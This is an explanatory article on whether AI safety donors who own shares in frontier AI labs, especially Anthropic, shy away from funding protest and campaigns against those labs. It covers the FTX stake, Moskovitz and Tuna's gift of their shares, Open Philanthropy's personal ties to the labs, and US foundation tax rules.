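# AI safety donors who own shares in frontier AI labs, and whether this softens campaigns against the labs

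## How a donor can come to own part of the company being campaigned against

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over it. Nonprofits do much of this work, and a handful of very rich donors supply much of their money. Several of those donors own, or once owned, shares in the companies that build the most advanced AI. Critics argue that the shares make these donors reluctant to fund protests, lawsuits and hostile publicity against the companies. The donors answer that money from the shares will fund more safety work, and that they choose their grants on other grounds.

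Frontier labs are the companies whose AI models are the most capable of their day, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic matters most to this dispute. It had only 15 to 20 employees in its early days, according to *The Making of Dario Amodei* (Big Technology, 2025). It listed on the stock market in November 2026 and was worth around $1.1 trillion the next day, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An early stake that looked like a risky investment made for charitable reasons can now be worth billions.

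Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures, mostly on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking adviser called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives much of his AI safety money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also pay for some safety work through the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which has a little over $10 million for independent research. Tallinn and other philanthropists contribute to that fund too.

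Much of this money funds work that labs tolerate or even welcome, such as technical research, training for young researchers and policy papers. An adversarial campaign puts organised pressure on a lab against its wishes, through protest, litigation or hostile publicity. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand that the company stop its part in the AI race. Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, sued it in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, an online dossier on the company's leadership and governance.

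### Why safety donors got the chance to buy

A start-up normally raises money from venture capital firms, which want some control in return. According to Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, the investors usually take seats on the board and receive preferred shares, which carry extra rights. Through the board they can hire and fire senior managers, approve the budget and influence decisions such as whether to sell the company. Founders who plan to spend years on research before they have much to sell might well prefer shareholders who won't interfere.

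Anthropic's founders seem to have thought the same way. Anthropic (2021) announced its Series A, its first large round of investment, on 28 May 2021. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, welcomed "investors that support us in this mission" and said he expected the company to focus on research for now. Rich people who already worried about AI fitted that description better than most venture capitalists.

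The early investors were people the founders knew or could easily meet. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, met Amodei through the woman Amodei later married. He told Big Technology that an investor at such an early stage has "essentially no data" and has to judge the people. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, came to invest through mutual acquaintances and shared Amodei's concern about powerful AI, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). He was one of several early investors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers and has long counted AI among its main concerns.

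Moskovitz says that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing". Both sides had ordinary reasons for the deal, since the lab wanted investors willing to wait for returns and the donors wanted the lab to be careful. The investment became awkward later, after some people in the safety movement decided that Anthropic was itself part of the problem and sought funding for a campaign against it.

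### The smaller investor-donors

Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A. Anthropic listed James McClave, Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Schmidt among the other participants but did not say how much each invested.

Among the less famous names, the Center for Emerging Risk Research is the clearest case of a donor that is also an investor. It is a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, renamed Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and now called Macroscopic Ventures. It committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation in early May 2021, the month of the Series A, and another $3 million to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory on cooperative AI that September. EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, a reference entry on effective altruism's main discussion site, gives these sums and puts the organisation's assets at around $200 million in mid-2022. A later entry, EA Forum's *Macroscopic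 Ventures*, confirms that the organisation invested in both the Series A and the Series B that followed, and puts its total grants for 2025 at about $30 million.

Macroscopic has grown since. In *Macroscopic Ventures*, its profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, it reports putting up to $100 million a year into grants and investments combined, and it expects to put in significantly more in coming years. The rise in Anthropic's value would explain that expectation, though this is a guess.

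Schmidt bought shares in Anthropic's Series A for a sum the company did not disclose. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy he founded with his wife Wendy, also helps pay for safety research alongside Anthropic, as a partner in the Frontier Model Forum's fund. McClave took part in both rounds, but he is not known as a large AI safety donor.

### The FTX stake

Bankman-Fried made by far the largest early purchase. He had backed several efforts to reduce the risk that AI might one day wipe out humanity (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*). In October 2021 an FTX subsidiary paid $500 million for Anthropic shares, according to a bankruptcy court motion reported by Unchained. Anthropic announced a total of $580 million for its Series B and named Bankman-Fried as the lead investor, so FTX would have supplied about 86% of the money. Two of his senior colleagues,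 Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part, as did Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

FTX got 13.56 per cent of Anthropic but no formal say in running it. Amodei told Big Technology that Bankman-Fried looked like a good fit because he was enthusiastic about AI and cared about safety, but that there were enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares.

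FTX collapsed in November 2022 with $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and Bankman-Fried is now serving 25 years in prison for fraud. The administrators of FTX's bankruptcy sold its Anthropic shares in 2024. By then FTX's stake had shrunk to 7.84 per cent because Anthropic had issued many new shares to other investors.

Published figures for what the estate received differ, mostly because there were two sales. In March 2024 the administrators agreed to sell about two-thirds of the holding for $884 million (Coinspeaker, *FTX Offloads Two-Thirds of Anthropic Stake for $884M amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*, 2024). A little over two months later they sold the remaining 15 million shares at $30 each for $452 million (Bitcoinist, *FTX Offloads Anthropic Shares in $450 Million Sale*). The two sales raised about $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what FTX had paid. The figures are consistent, since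 $884 million at $30 a share buys roughly 29.5 million shares, which is two-thirds of a holding of 44.5 million.

Mathews and Goldman, writing in *Fortune*, give $884 million as the price of the whole stake, which leaves out the second sale. In a later *Fortune* article, Grigera Naón mistakenly writes that the trading firm Jane Street spent $1.34 billion on the shares, which is the total all the buyers paid. Jane Street bought nearly $100 million of shares in the March sale, and an investment company linked to the Abu Dhabi government bought nearly $500 million, according to the court documents reported in Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The $35 billion in the *Fortune* headline also makes more sense as the value of the entire block at Anthropic's listing than of Jane Street's share.

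The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers. One of the buyers was the Ford Foundation, a large general-purpose charity, so a grantmaker can also come to own shares in a frontier lab without having been close to its founders.

### Four channels

Owning the shares gives a donor a conflict of interest because the investment could bias decisions the donor makes on behalf of the cause, even if it never does. This bias could affect a grant in at least four ways.

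*Personal gain* is the most obvious way that owning shares could soften a campaign. Suppose a donor holds $2 billion of a lab's shares, and a group asks for $1 million to campaign against that lab. If the campaign has a one in a hundred chance of cutting the share price by a tenth, its expected cost to the donor is $2 million, twice the size of the grant. These figures are invented, and most campaigns probably don't change a company's value. But with a holding this large, even a remote chance of lowering the share price can cost the donor more than the grant. Donors who irrevocably give their shares away no longer have this personal stake, and Moskovitz and Tuna say they moved theirs into a nonprofit in early 2025.

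*The giving budget* still depends on the share price after such a transfer. If a foundation holds the shares, the same $2 million comes out of its future grants. This channel is harder to dismiss than greed because it affects even donors who want nothing for themselves. Someone who believes that the next billion dollars of safety research will save lives has a respectable reason not to put that money at risk. A donor who thinks the labs must slow down could instead accept a lower share price as part of the cost of success.

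Groups that hope for donations from a lab's shareholders might also hesitate to picket the lab. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to philanthropy, though Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pledge is not legally binding. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that nonprofits are already preparing to grow on the proceeds.

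*Judgement and social ties* can influence a donor even without a financial stake. A person who has backed a company and told friends it was the responsible choice will find it harder to conclude that the company is dangerous. Personal relationships also matter in their own right, and would remain even if the donor sold every share. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, once shared a home with Dario Amodei and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. He joined Anthropic himself in January 2025.

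*Fear of losing access* is a donor's worry about losing information from a lab and contact with people there. Moskovitz served as a board observer at Anthropic, which let him attend board meetings without a vote. An observer hears about plans early and can object in private, and might expect the invitations to stop after funding a protest outside the lab. Donors without shares can have the same worry, for instance if the researchers they fund depend on a lab's cooperation.

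The four have different remedies. Selling the shares and spending the money elsewhere would end the first two but would not affect the third. Barring a conflicted person from a grant decision deals with that person's friendships, but it does little about the budget if everyone else making the decision depends on the same shares.

### What would count as evidence

A funding announcement, a seat at board meetings or a marriage shows that a donor has a conflict of interest. To say that the conflict softened a campaign is to claim that the donor refused a grant, reduced it or attached conditions to it, but would have paid in full without the shares. Nobody can directly observe what the donor would have done without the shares, so the claim has to rest on comparisons or documents.

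The best document would be a message from a donor or grant officer saying they rejected a group because funding it could harm the lab or lower the value of the shares. A rejected applicant's account is weaker evidence, since the applicant may be guessing and has a grievance.

Timing could also help show whether owning shares affects what a donor funds. If a donor funded confrontational work before buying the shares, stopped while holding them and resumed after selling, a general distaste for protest would be hard to accept as the explanation. That distaste also wouldn't easily explain why a donor with shares in Anthropic funds campaigns against OpenAI and Google but refuses to fund them against Anthropic. The donor would need to show a real difference in how the companies behave. Grants to groups that attack the donor's own lab are evidence against softening, and they are stronger evidence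 when they are large by the donor's usual standards.

It is hard to tell whether owning shares changes what donors fund, mainly because the people who bought shares in Anthropic generally thought a careful lab could do good. Many of them would have preferred research and quiet persuasion to hunger strikes even if they had never owned a share, so their shares and their grants may both follow from the same belief. A campaign group may also be turned down because it is badly run, or because the foundation's lawyers are nervous about anything close to lobbying, which American tax law restricts for private foundations.

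By this standard, the smaller cases prove very little. The past grantees in EA Forum's entry on Macroscopic are research and policy bodies, such as the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Institute for Law and AI, and none is a protest group. But a funder with Macroscopic's stated interests, which are conflict, malevolent actors and the welfare of AI systems, could choose the same grantees without owning any shares. FTX is even less informative, because there were hardly any campaigns against frontier labs for Bankman-Fried to refuse. He held the stake for about thirteen months before his exchange failed, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off the public argument over AI, only at the end of the month in which the exchange failed.

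Grant records also don't show requests that groups decided not to make. A group that expects a donor who owns shares in a lab to say no may never apply, or may drop the protest from its proposal before sending it. The campaign then loses as much as it would if the donor had refused.

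## Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and the Anthropic shares held for charity

The charge of going soft on Anthropic matters most in the case of Moskovitz and Tuna, because so many AI safety groups depend on their money. Coacci reports in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that the couple have given away more than $4 billion across all their causes, including over $600 million in 2025. They no longer own the shares that critics complain about, having given them to a nonprofit more than a year and a half before Anthropic listed. The gift removes some, but not all, of the reasons to suspect their grantmaking.

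### From investors to donors of the shares

Moskovitz, an early donor to OpenAI, had already fallen out with its leaders as it became more of a business, according to the *New York Times* article that Jacobine excerpts. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI with a similar complaint, which gave an investor with Moskovitz's worries good reason to back them. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology.

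Anthropic did not publish how much Moskovitz paid for his shares. Its Series A in May 2021 raised $124 million from all investors combined, so he paid less than that if he bought only in that round. Coacci values the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna later gave away at $500 million, which is at least four times as much.

As a board observer, Moskovitz would usually have seen the same papers as the directors, in confidence, without owing the company a director's legal duties. This was a sensible role to want for someone who invested in the hope of making a lab more careful. Outsiders can't judge how well it worked because board discussions are private.

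The couple moved the stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told the *New York Times* that they did so to avoid profiting personally from selling the stock on the public market. Coacci describes the recipient as a "nonprofit vehicle" meant to reinvest the returns. Reinvesting could mean making grants, buying other investments or both.

### Which nonprofit has the shares

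Levine declined to name the nonprofit. Good Ventures Foundation, the couple's main foundation, is the obvious guess, and some critics state it as fact. The tax returns in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* do not confirm it because they stop at June 2024, at least six months before the transfer. In June 2024, the foundation had $7.94 billion in assets, and Moskovitz and Tuna were two of its three directors.

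A private foundation has to list its large donors and investments in its public tax return, so if Good Ventures Foundation received the shares, its return for the year to June 2025 should show them. Kindora, a site that profiles grantmakers, lists some of the foundation's more recent grants but not its shareholdings.

Other candidates include the Open Philanthropy Action Fund and Coefficient Giving Advisors. Tuna has also been president or a director of these and other nonprofits, according to Siviq, which compiles the posts people hold at nonprofits. These organisations file the ordinary nonprofit return instead of the one for private foundations, and ordinary nonprofits can generally keep their donors' names private. The couple could also have used a new organisation or a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity whose donor recommends where the money goes.

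Tax would have been one reason to avoid a private foundation. A donor who gives unlisted shares to a private foundation can usually deduct only their original cost, while a donor who gives them to a public charity can deduct their full market value, within limits tied to the donor's income. The difference would be large for shares that had risen as much as these, though there is no evidence that it decided the choice.

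Anthropic did not have to disclose the name when it listed, either. US securities rules require a company going public to name its directors, its senior executives, anyone with more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares, and anyone selling shares in the offering. The prospectus need not name a smaller shareholder that keeps its shares.

Without knowing which entity holds the shares, grantees of the couple's various organisations cannot tell whether their own budgets depend on Anthropic. It is also unclear which tax rules apply.

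### What the stake was worth at the listing

The *New York Times* says only that the shares would be worth billions of dollars. A rough estimate is about $9 billion, if the $500 million figure dates from around March 2025. A funding round that month valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, which would make the stake 0.8 per cent of the company. The estimate applies that percentage to the $1.1 trillion at which Anthropic traded the day after its listing.

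The $500 million may instead reflect Anthropic's valuation later in 2025, after a September round valued it at $183 billion. The stake would then have been less than 0.3 per cent of the company and worth about $3 billion at the listing. Both estimates are probably too high, because Anthropic has since issued many new shares, which reduces the fraction each existing holder owns.

Estimates of the company's value in its first days of trading also differ widely. Nolan puts it at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and says it later slipped closer to $1 trillion, while ABC News reported $1.5 trillion. The price was moving, and outlets may also differ over whether to count shares that employees are due to receive. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the share price as $83 in the offering and $88.91 at the close of the second day.

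### What Moskovitz says about Anthropic's pace

Moskovitz has publicly criticized Anthropic despite investing in it. "A.I. is moving too fast," he said in the statement that the *New York Times* published on the day of the listing. "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." The newspaper reports that he has voiced the same worry in several social media posts.

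His statement calls for slower development and does not ask Anthropic to postpone the listing. A company could in principle go public on schedule and still slow its research, but that is harder to believe when shareholders have just paid so much and will expect growth. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale held alongside it.

The statement is evidence against the crudest version of the charge. A man concerned mainly with the share price would hardly have told a national newspaper that day that the company was going too fast. But a statement demands far less of a donor than a campaign does. Moskovitz was also speaking about the whole industry, and a slowdown that applied equally to every lab might leave Anthropic's lead intact.

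More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco on the same day. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful AI without human direction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, was among them. Moskovitz and the protesters both want development to slow down. The dispute about his shares is over whether he would fund pressure like theirs, and his public statements aren't enough to answer that.

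### What the gift changed

The gift ended the couple's personal financial interest in these Anthropic shares. A charity may not return its assets to its donors, so the shares' gain in value since early 2025, probably several billion dollars, belongs to charity.

Personal gain was never a very convincing motive, though. In 2010 Moskovitz and Tuna signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by the very rich to give away at least half their wealth, and Coacci reports that they aim to donate as much as possible as quickly as possible. They would probably have given away most of the proceeds even if they had kept the shares in their own names. Since they were already giving away billions, they seem to have had little reason to distort their grants to gain a few billion more to give away, unless they cared about what the money would do.

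Moskovitz may still have a smaller personal interest. His fortune dates back to his early days at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also develops large AI models. If he still owns Meta shares, he has a stake in one of Anthropic's competitors and could lose money if a campaign slowed the whole industry.

The gift may have made the conflict worse where the giving budget is concerned. While the couple owned the shares, a fall in the price reduced a private fortune that they could spend on anything. Now the whole loss falls on money that can only go to charity. On the $9 billion estimate, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the nonprofit $900 million, more than the couple's reported giving for all of 2025. On the $3 billion estimate, the loss would be $300 million, which a conscientious grantmaker would still find hard to ignore.

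It would not stop their giving, however. Coacci puts Moskovitz's remaining fortune at $10 billion and says the couple have placed another $10 billion in Good Ventures. The Anthropic shares would make up between an eighth and a third of the three holdings combined. The couple could cover a large loss with their other money if they chose to.

The nonprofit can also reduce its financial interest in Anthropic by selling shares. This was difficult before the listing, because unlisted shares have few buyers and the company often has a say in who can buy them. Existing shareholders usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell freely, but after that, keeping the shares is a choice. If the nonprofit sold its shares and spread the money across many companies, it would have little financial reason to care about a protest against Anthropic. Keeping them all would mean betting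 charitable money on the growth of a company that Moskovitz thinks should slow down.

There is a respectable argument for that bet. If Anthropic is going to grow anyway, the shares will pay for safety work just when the danger is greatest. Even so, someone who believes what Moskovitz now says about the pace of AI should accept some loss on the shares in return for a slowdown. The size of that loss should depend on how likely the campaign is to work, and donors may well be sceptical about that whether or not they own shares in the labs.

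The gift did not remove any loyalty Moskovitz may feel to a company he helped to get started, or Open Philanthropy's family ties to its founders. However, he has already turned away from OpenAI, another AI company he had supported. That support was a donation and brought him no shares, but the two cases differ in too many other ways for a comparison to prove much about the effect of owning shares.

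He probably has less access to lose than before. The *New York Times* refers to his time as an observer in the past tense, and investors' rights to send an observer normally end when a company lists, partly because a listed company must be careful about giving some shareholders information that others lack. He could still value his personal contacts there.

The shares give almost no power over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. A holder with less than 1 per cent cannot outvote the founders' company. "To promote safety" was a plausible reason to invest in 2021, when Anthropic was tiny and Moskovitz could attend its board. It is a much weaker reason to keep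 the shares now, except that they can fund grants.

### What the tax rules cover

American tax law is stricter with private foundations than with other charities. A private foundation usually gets its money from one family or company, which often controls it too. Congress wrote most of the special rules in 1969, when it was worried that rich families were using foundations to keep control of their businesses and to make deals that favoured themselves. Breaking the rules triggers penalty taxes, which become very heavy if the foundation does not correct the violation.

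The rule on *excess business holdings* limits how much of a company a foundation can own. The foundation and its insiders (its managers, its major donors and their families) may generally hold no more than 20 per cent of the voting stock between them, or 35 per cent if unrelated people control the company. A foundation that goes over the limit because of a gift normally has five years to sell the excess. The rule does not apply if the foundation has no more than 2 per cent of both the votes and the value of the company.

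On either estimate the Anthropic stake is well under 2 per cent. More importantly, the limit applies to how much of a company a foundation owns, regardless of how much of the foundation's money is in that company. A foundation could hold all its assets in Anthropic, and depend entirely on Anthropic's success, without coming near the limit. Congress set the limit to stop foundations from controlling businesses, and a small stake in a trillion-dollar company gives no control.

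*Self-dealing* means business between a foundation and its insiders, and the law forbids most of it even when the price is fair. If a private foundation holds the shares, Moskovitz could not buy them from it or use them as security for a loan of his own. The ban also covers using a foundation's assets for an insider's benefit. That rule would be hard to apply to a rejected grant application, because a foundation that turns down a protest group has not spent or lent anything. The couple also gave away their own stake, so they would not gain from the refusal.

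The rule against *jeopardising investments* penalises a foundation, and sometimes its managers, for taking careless risks with money it needs for its charitable work. The tax authorities consider the whole portfolio, including whether it is diversified. The rule exempts investments made mainly for a charitable purpose if profit is not a significant aim. It also generally does not cover investments the foundation received as a pure gift, which would include shares like these. State law partly fills this gap by requiring charities to decide within a reasonable time whether to keep donated property, and to diversify unless they have a good reason not to.

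A private foundation must also pay out roughly 5 per cent of its investment assets each year. Anthropic shares worth $9 billion would add about $450 million to that minimum, and the amount would rise and fall with the share price after a delay. Groups that received the extra grants would then have budgets that partly depended on Anthropic's share price, probably without knowing it.

Most of these rules do not apply if the nonprofit is a public charity. The limit on excess business holdings also covers donor-advised funds and a few other cases, but the payout requirement does not.

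None of these rules deals with bias in choosing grants. A foundation does not have to tell an applicant that it owns shares in the company the applicant wants to campaign against, and a director who helped to found or finance that company does not have to withdraw from the decision. Adding these requirements would not fully solve the problem, because the law mostly protects a charity from insiders who put their own interests ahead of the charity's, and here the charity itself has the financial interest. A director who refused a grant to protect the value of the charity's shares could sincerely claim to be acting in the charity's interest.

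### Too quiet or too loud

Critics sympathetic to protest believe the couple's shares make them too gentle with Anthropic. The best-known complaint comes from the dispute over PauseAI US, a protest group that Open Philanthropy declined to fund. Kevin Bass, who posts on social media as kevinnbass (2026), makes almost the opposite complaint about the same shares. He argues that Anthropic's success enriches the groups that warn about AI, which then frighten the public and build support for regulation that suits Anthropic. He also claims METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cannot judge Anthropic independently, because organisations that fund METR would suffer if Anthropic failed.

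Bass states as fact that Good Ventures Foundation holds the shares, which the couple's spokesman has not confirmed. He also says that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, which is wrong even if the foundation does hold the shares. When a nonprofit sells Anthropic shares to other investors, the money comes from the buyers, not from Anthropic. Still, a group can depend on a company's share price without receiving money from the company, and this part of his argument applies to any grantee whose funder has a large, undiversified stake.

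The two complaints are partly compatible. A funder could pay for a lot of work on the dangers of AI in general while avoiding anything aimed at Anthropic. The larger recent grants that Kindora lists for Good Ventures Foundation would fit that description. They include $3 million and $1.5 million for MATS, which trains safety researchers, $2.5 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and two grants totalling $4.5 million for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. None of the larger grants is to a group known mainly for protesting against AI labs.

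This is weak evidence of softening. Nearly all the recent grants on the list are about $1.5 million or more, while the foundation's median grant is $111,000, and a small protest group would be more likely to ask for an amount near the median. As with Macroscopic, a simple preference for research and policy work would also explain the list.

The couple say they invested for the sake of safety and then gave the shares away so that they would not profit. The second claim is easier to check than the first, and the date of the gift allows a partial test of whether the hope of personal profit had discouraged them from funding Anthropic's opponents. If it had, they should have become more willing to fund them after early 2025. If they were worried about the charitable budget, or had never thought that protest works, the gift would have made little difference. A later change in their grants would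 still need careful interpretation, because over the same months Anthropic was growing much more powerful and Moskovitz was becoming more alarmed about it.

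## Open Philanthropy's personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmakers had personal ties to frontier labs, separate from the couple's shares. Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, ran Open Philanthropy alone or jointly until 2023, and another senior staff member sat on Anthropic's board. These ties began with a grant to OpenAI, four years before Anthropic's first large funding round.

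### The grant that came with a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, so the money bought no shares. The grant gave Karnofsky a seat on the board, where he and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected more benefit from this partnership than from the work the money funded. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

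Open Philanthropy reasoned that a few companies and institutes would probably build the most powerful AI, and that a funder close to one of them could influence how seriously it took the risks. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the most likely candidates, and said it had relied largely on its technical advisers for that view. It also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

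People who worked at OpenAI may therefore have helped supply the expert opinion behind a grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did not name the advisers it relied on, and it also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations. The prediction that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important was correct. But judging whether its leaders deserved $30 million and a public endorsement was harder, and friendship was more likely to distort that judgement than the prediction.

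Readers in 2017 could weigh these ties for themselves. But in August 2017, five months after the grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped disclosing such relationships publicly and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason. Staff still had to declare relevant relationships internally before anyone approved a grant.

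GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, kept publishing disclosures of personal ties. Its *Relationship Disclosures* (2013, last updated May 2025) even lists a former employee who rented a flat from a board member of a grantee. Daniela Amodei sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell reports that she recuses herself from decisions about two global health charities because their chief executives were also trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Open Philanthropy had much closer ties to Anthropic but published much less about how it handled them.

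### Karnofsky's route to Anthropic

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left to found Anthropic. Alexander Berger became Open Philanthropy's joint chief executive that year and oversaw global health and wellbeing, while Karnofsky remained responsible for the AI grants. For about two years, Karnofsky was in charge of the largest AI safety grant programme while married to Anthropic's president.

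In March 2023 Karnofsky took leave to work on safety standards, under which labs would agree not to build or release systems that evaluators found too dangerous. He wrote in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023) that his wife had made a non-binding pledge to give 80 per cent of her Anthropic shares to charity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. He also wrote that he often opened meetings by declaring the conflict, and that he might decide he could not work in the area at all.

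Karnofsky stayed at Open Philanthropy, but in July 2023 he stepped down as co-CEO and became Director of AI Strategy, as he announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023). Outsiders could easily have taken the new title to mean that he still directed the AI grants.

Karnofsky left in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024), he wrote that he no longer did much grantmaking and that confusion about this was a significant problem. He said Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity, especially as he was "married to the President of a major AI company". He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board, "at least for the time being".

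Karnofsky withdrew from grantmaking as a whole. Unlike a recusal, his announcement did not identify which decisions he was staying out of, such as grants to Anthropic's critics, or when he began doing so. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, praised his work at length and did not mention the marriage.

One reader guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether the couple would sell. Karnofsky replied that the decision was his wife's and that her shares carried important voting rights. He argued that selling wouldn't change much anyway, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to Anthropic's president, "equity or no". He also said that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the measures he advocated would mostly lower the value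 of the shares if they had any effect. These statements are some evidence of good faith, but if he is right about the marriage, selling shares would do little to resolve conflicts like his.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman report that the company had not announced the hire, and that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models. At Carnegie, he had written about the principles behind this kind of voluntary commitment, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had become a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

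Despite these ties, Karnofsky is unlikely to have done much to soften campaigns against the labs. There were few such campaigns to fund while he ran the AI grants, and he was already stepping back when protest groups began to organise in 2023. He probably had a more lasting influence on whom Open Philanthropy hired and what work those people came to consider sensible.

### A grantmaker on Anthropic's board

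Luke Muehlhauser's position attracted less attention but was in some ways more awkward. He led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, and by 2023 he was also a director of Anthropic. In May 2024 Anthropic announced that he was stepping down to focus on Open Philanthropy. The company did not say when he had joined the board, but Daniela Amodei thanked him for helping it through its "first phase of growth".

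Unlike Moskovitz, who was only an observer, Muehlhauser owed Anthropic a director's duty of loyalty. If a group had asked his team in early 2024 to fund a campaign against Anthropic, he would have had confidential knowledge of the company and a duty not to harm it for someone else's benefit. The obvious course would have been to recuse himself, but his colleagues would then have had to decide whether to fund a campaign against a company their manager helped govern. There is no public record of such an application.

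Muehlhauser said he resigned from the board because the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy work. Some people in the safety movement thought he had given up the more useful of the two jobs, since there are many grantmakers and very few seats on the board of a frontier lab. Their objection is fair, because Open Philanthropy had joined OpenAI's board in the belief that insiders could make a lab safer, and a ban on all such ties would rule out that strategy.

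### Criticism in Washington

The ties had become a political story by October 2023, when *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon wrote that the network was pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of their agenda, which could crowd out other worries and benefit the leading AI companies tied to the network. Lazzaro (2023) repeated the charge in *Fortune* a few days later and described the influence as covert.

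Conservative outlets also took up the story. The Daily Caller News Foundation presented it as a left-wing billionaire's project. In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that places the fellows, had received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy.

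A company can gain from regulation when the rules cost its smaller rivals more. If the government required a licence to train advanced AI, for instance, Anthropic could afford the lawyers and safety tests, but a new competitor might not be able to. Bass's later complaint about regulation that suits Anthropic follows the same logic. The fellowships show that Open Philanthropy had influence and that some of its people had ties to labs, but not that it wanted such rules or made a decision for a lab's benefit.

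Berger (2024) answered the criticism in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, five months after the Politico article. He wrote that it was good that people were asking hard questions about everyone's incentives, including Open Philanthropy's. He wanted more funders to enter the field, and said that the existing grantees disagreed profoundly about the risks. As an example, he cited one group of researchers who found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, and a RAND paper which reported that current models did not increase the risk.

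Disagreement among grantees is a reasonable answer to the complaint that Open Philanthropy funds only one opinion about AI, but a weaker answer to the complaint about lab ties, because people can disagree about pathogens and still all be reluctant to attack Anthropic. Within about two months of Berger's reply, Karnofsky had left the staff and Muehlhauser had left Anthropic's board. Neither man blamed the press for his departure, but both departures separated roles that critics had objected to seeing combined.

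### How a departing researcher weighed the move

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He had mainly been a researcher rather than a grantmaker, and had led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Open Philanthropy set its priorities partly based on the team's conclusions.

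In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith writes frankly about the drawbacks of the move. He worried that working at Anthropic would restrict what he could say, so he negotiated an arrangement under which he needs the company's approval only for public writing about his work there. He also worried that his views would drift towards those of his colleagues. He recognised that owning shares could make him less willing to push for things that hurt the company commercially, and planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. He conceded that Anthropic was absorbing much of the safety movement's talent, and that this might make people less willing to criticise it.

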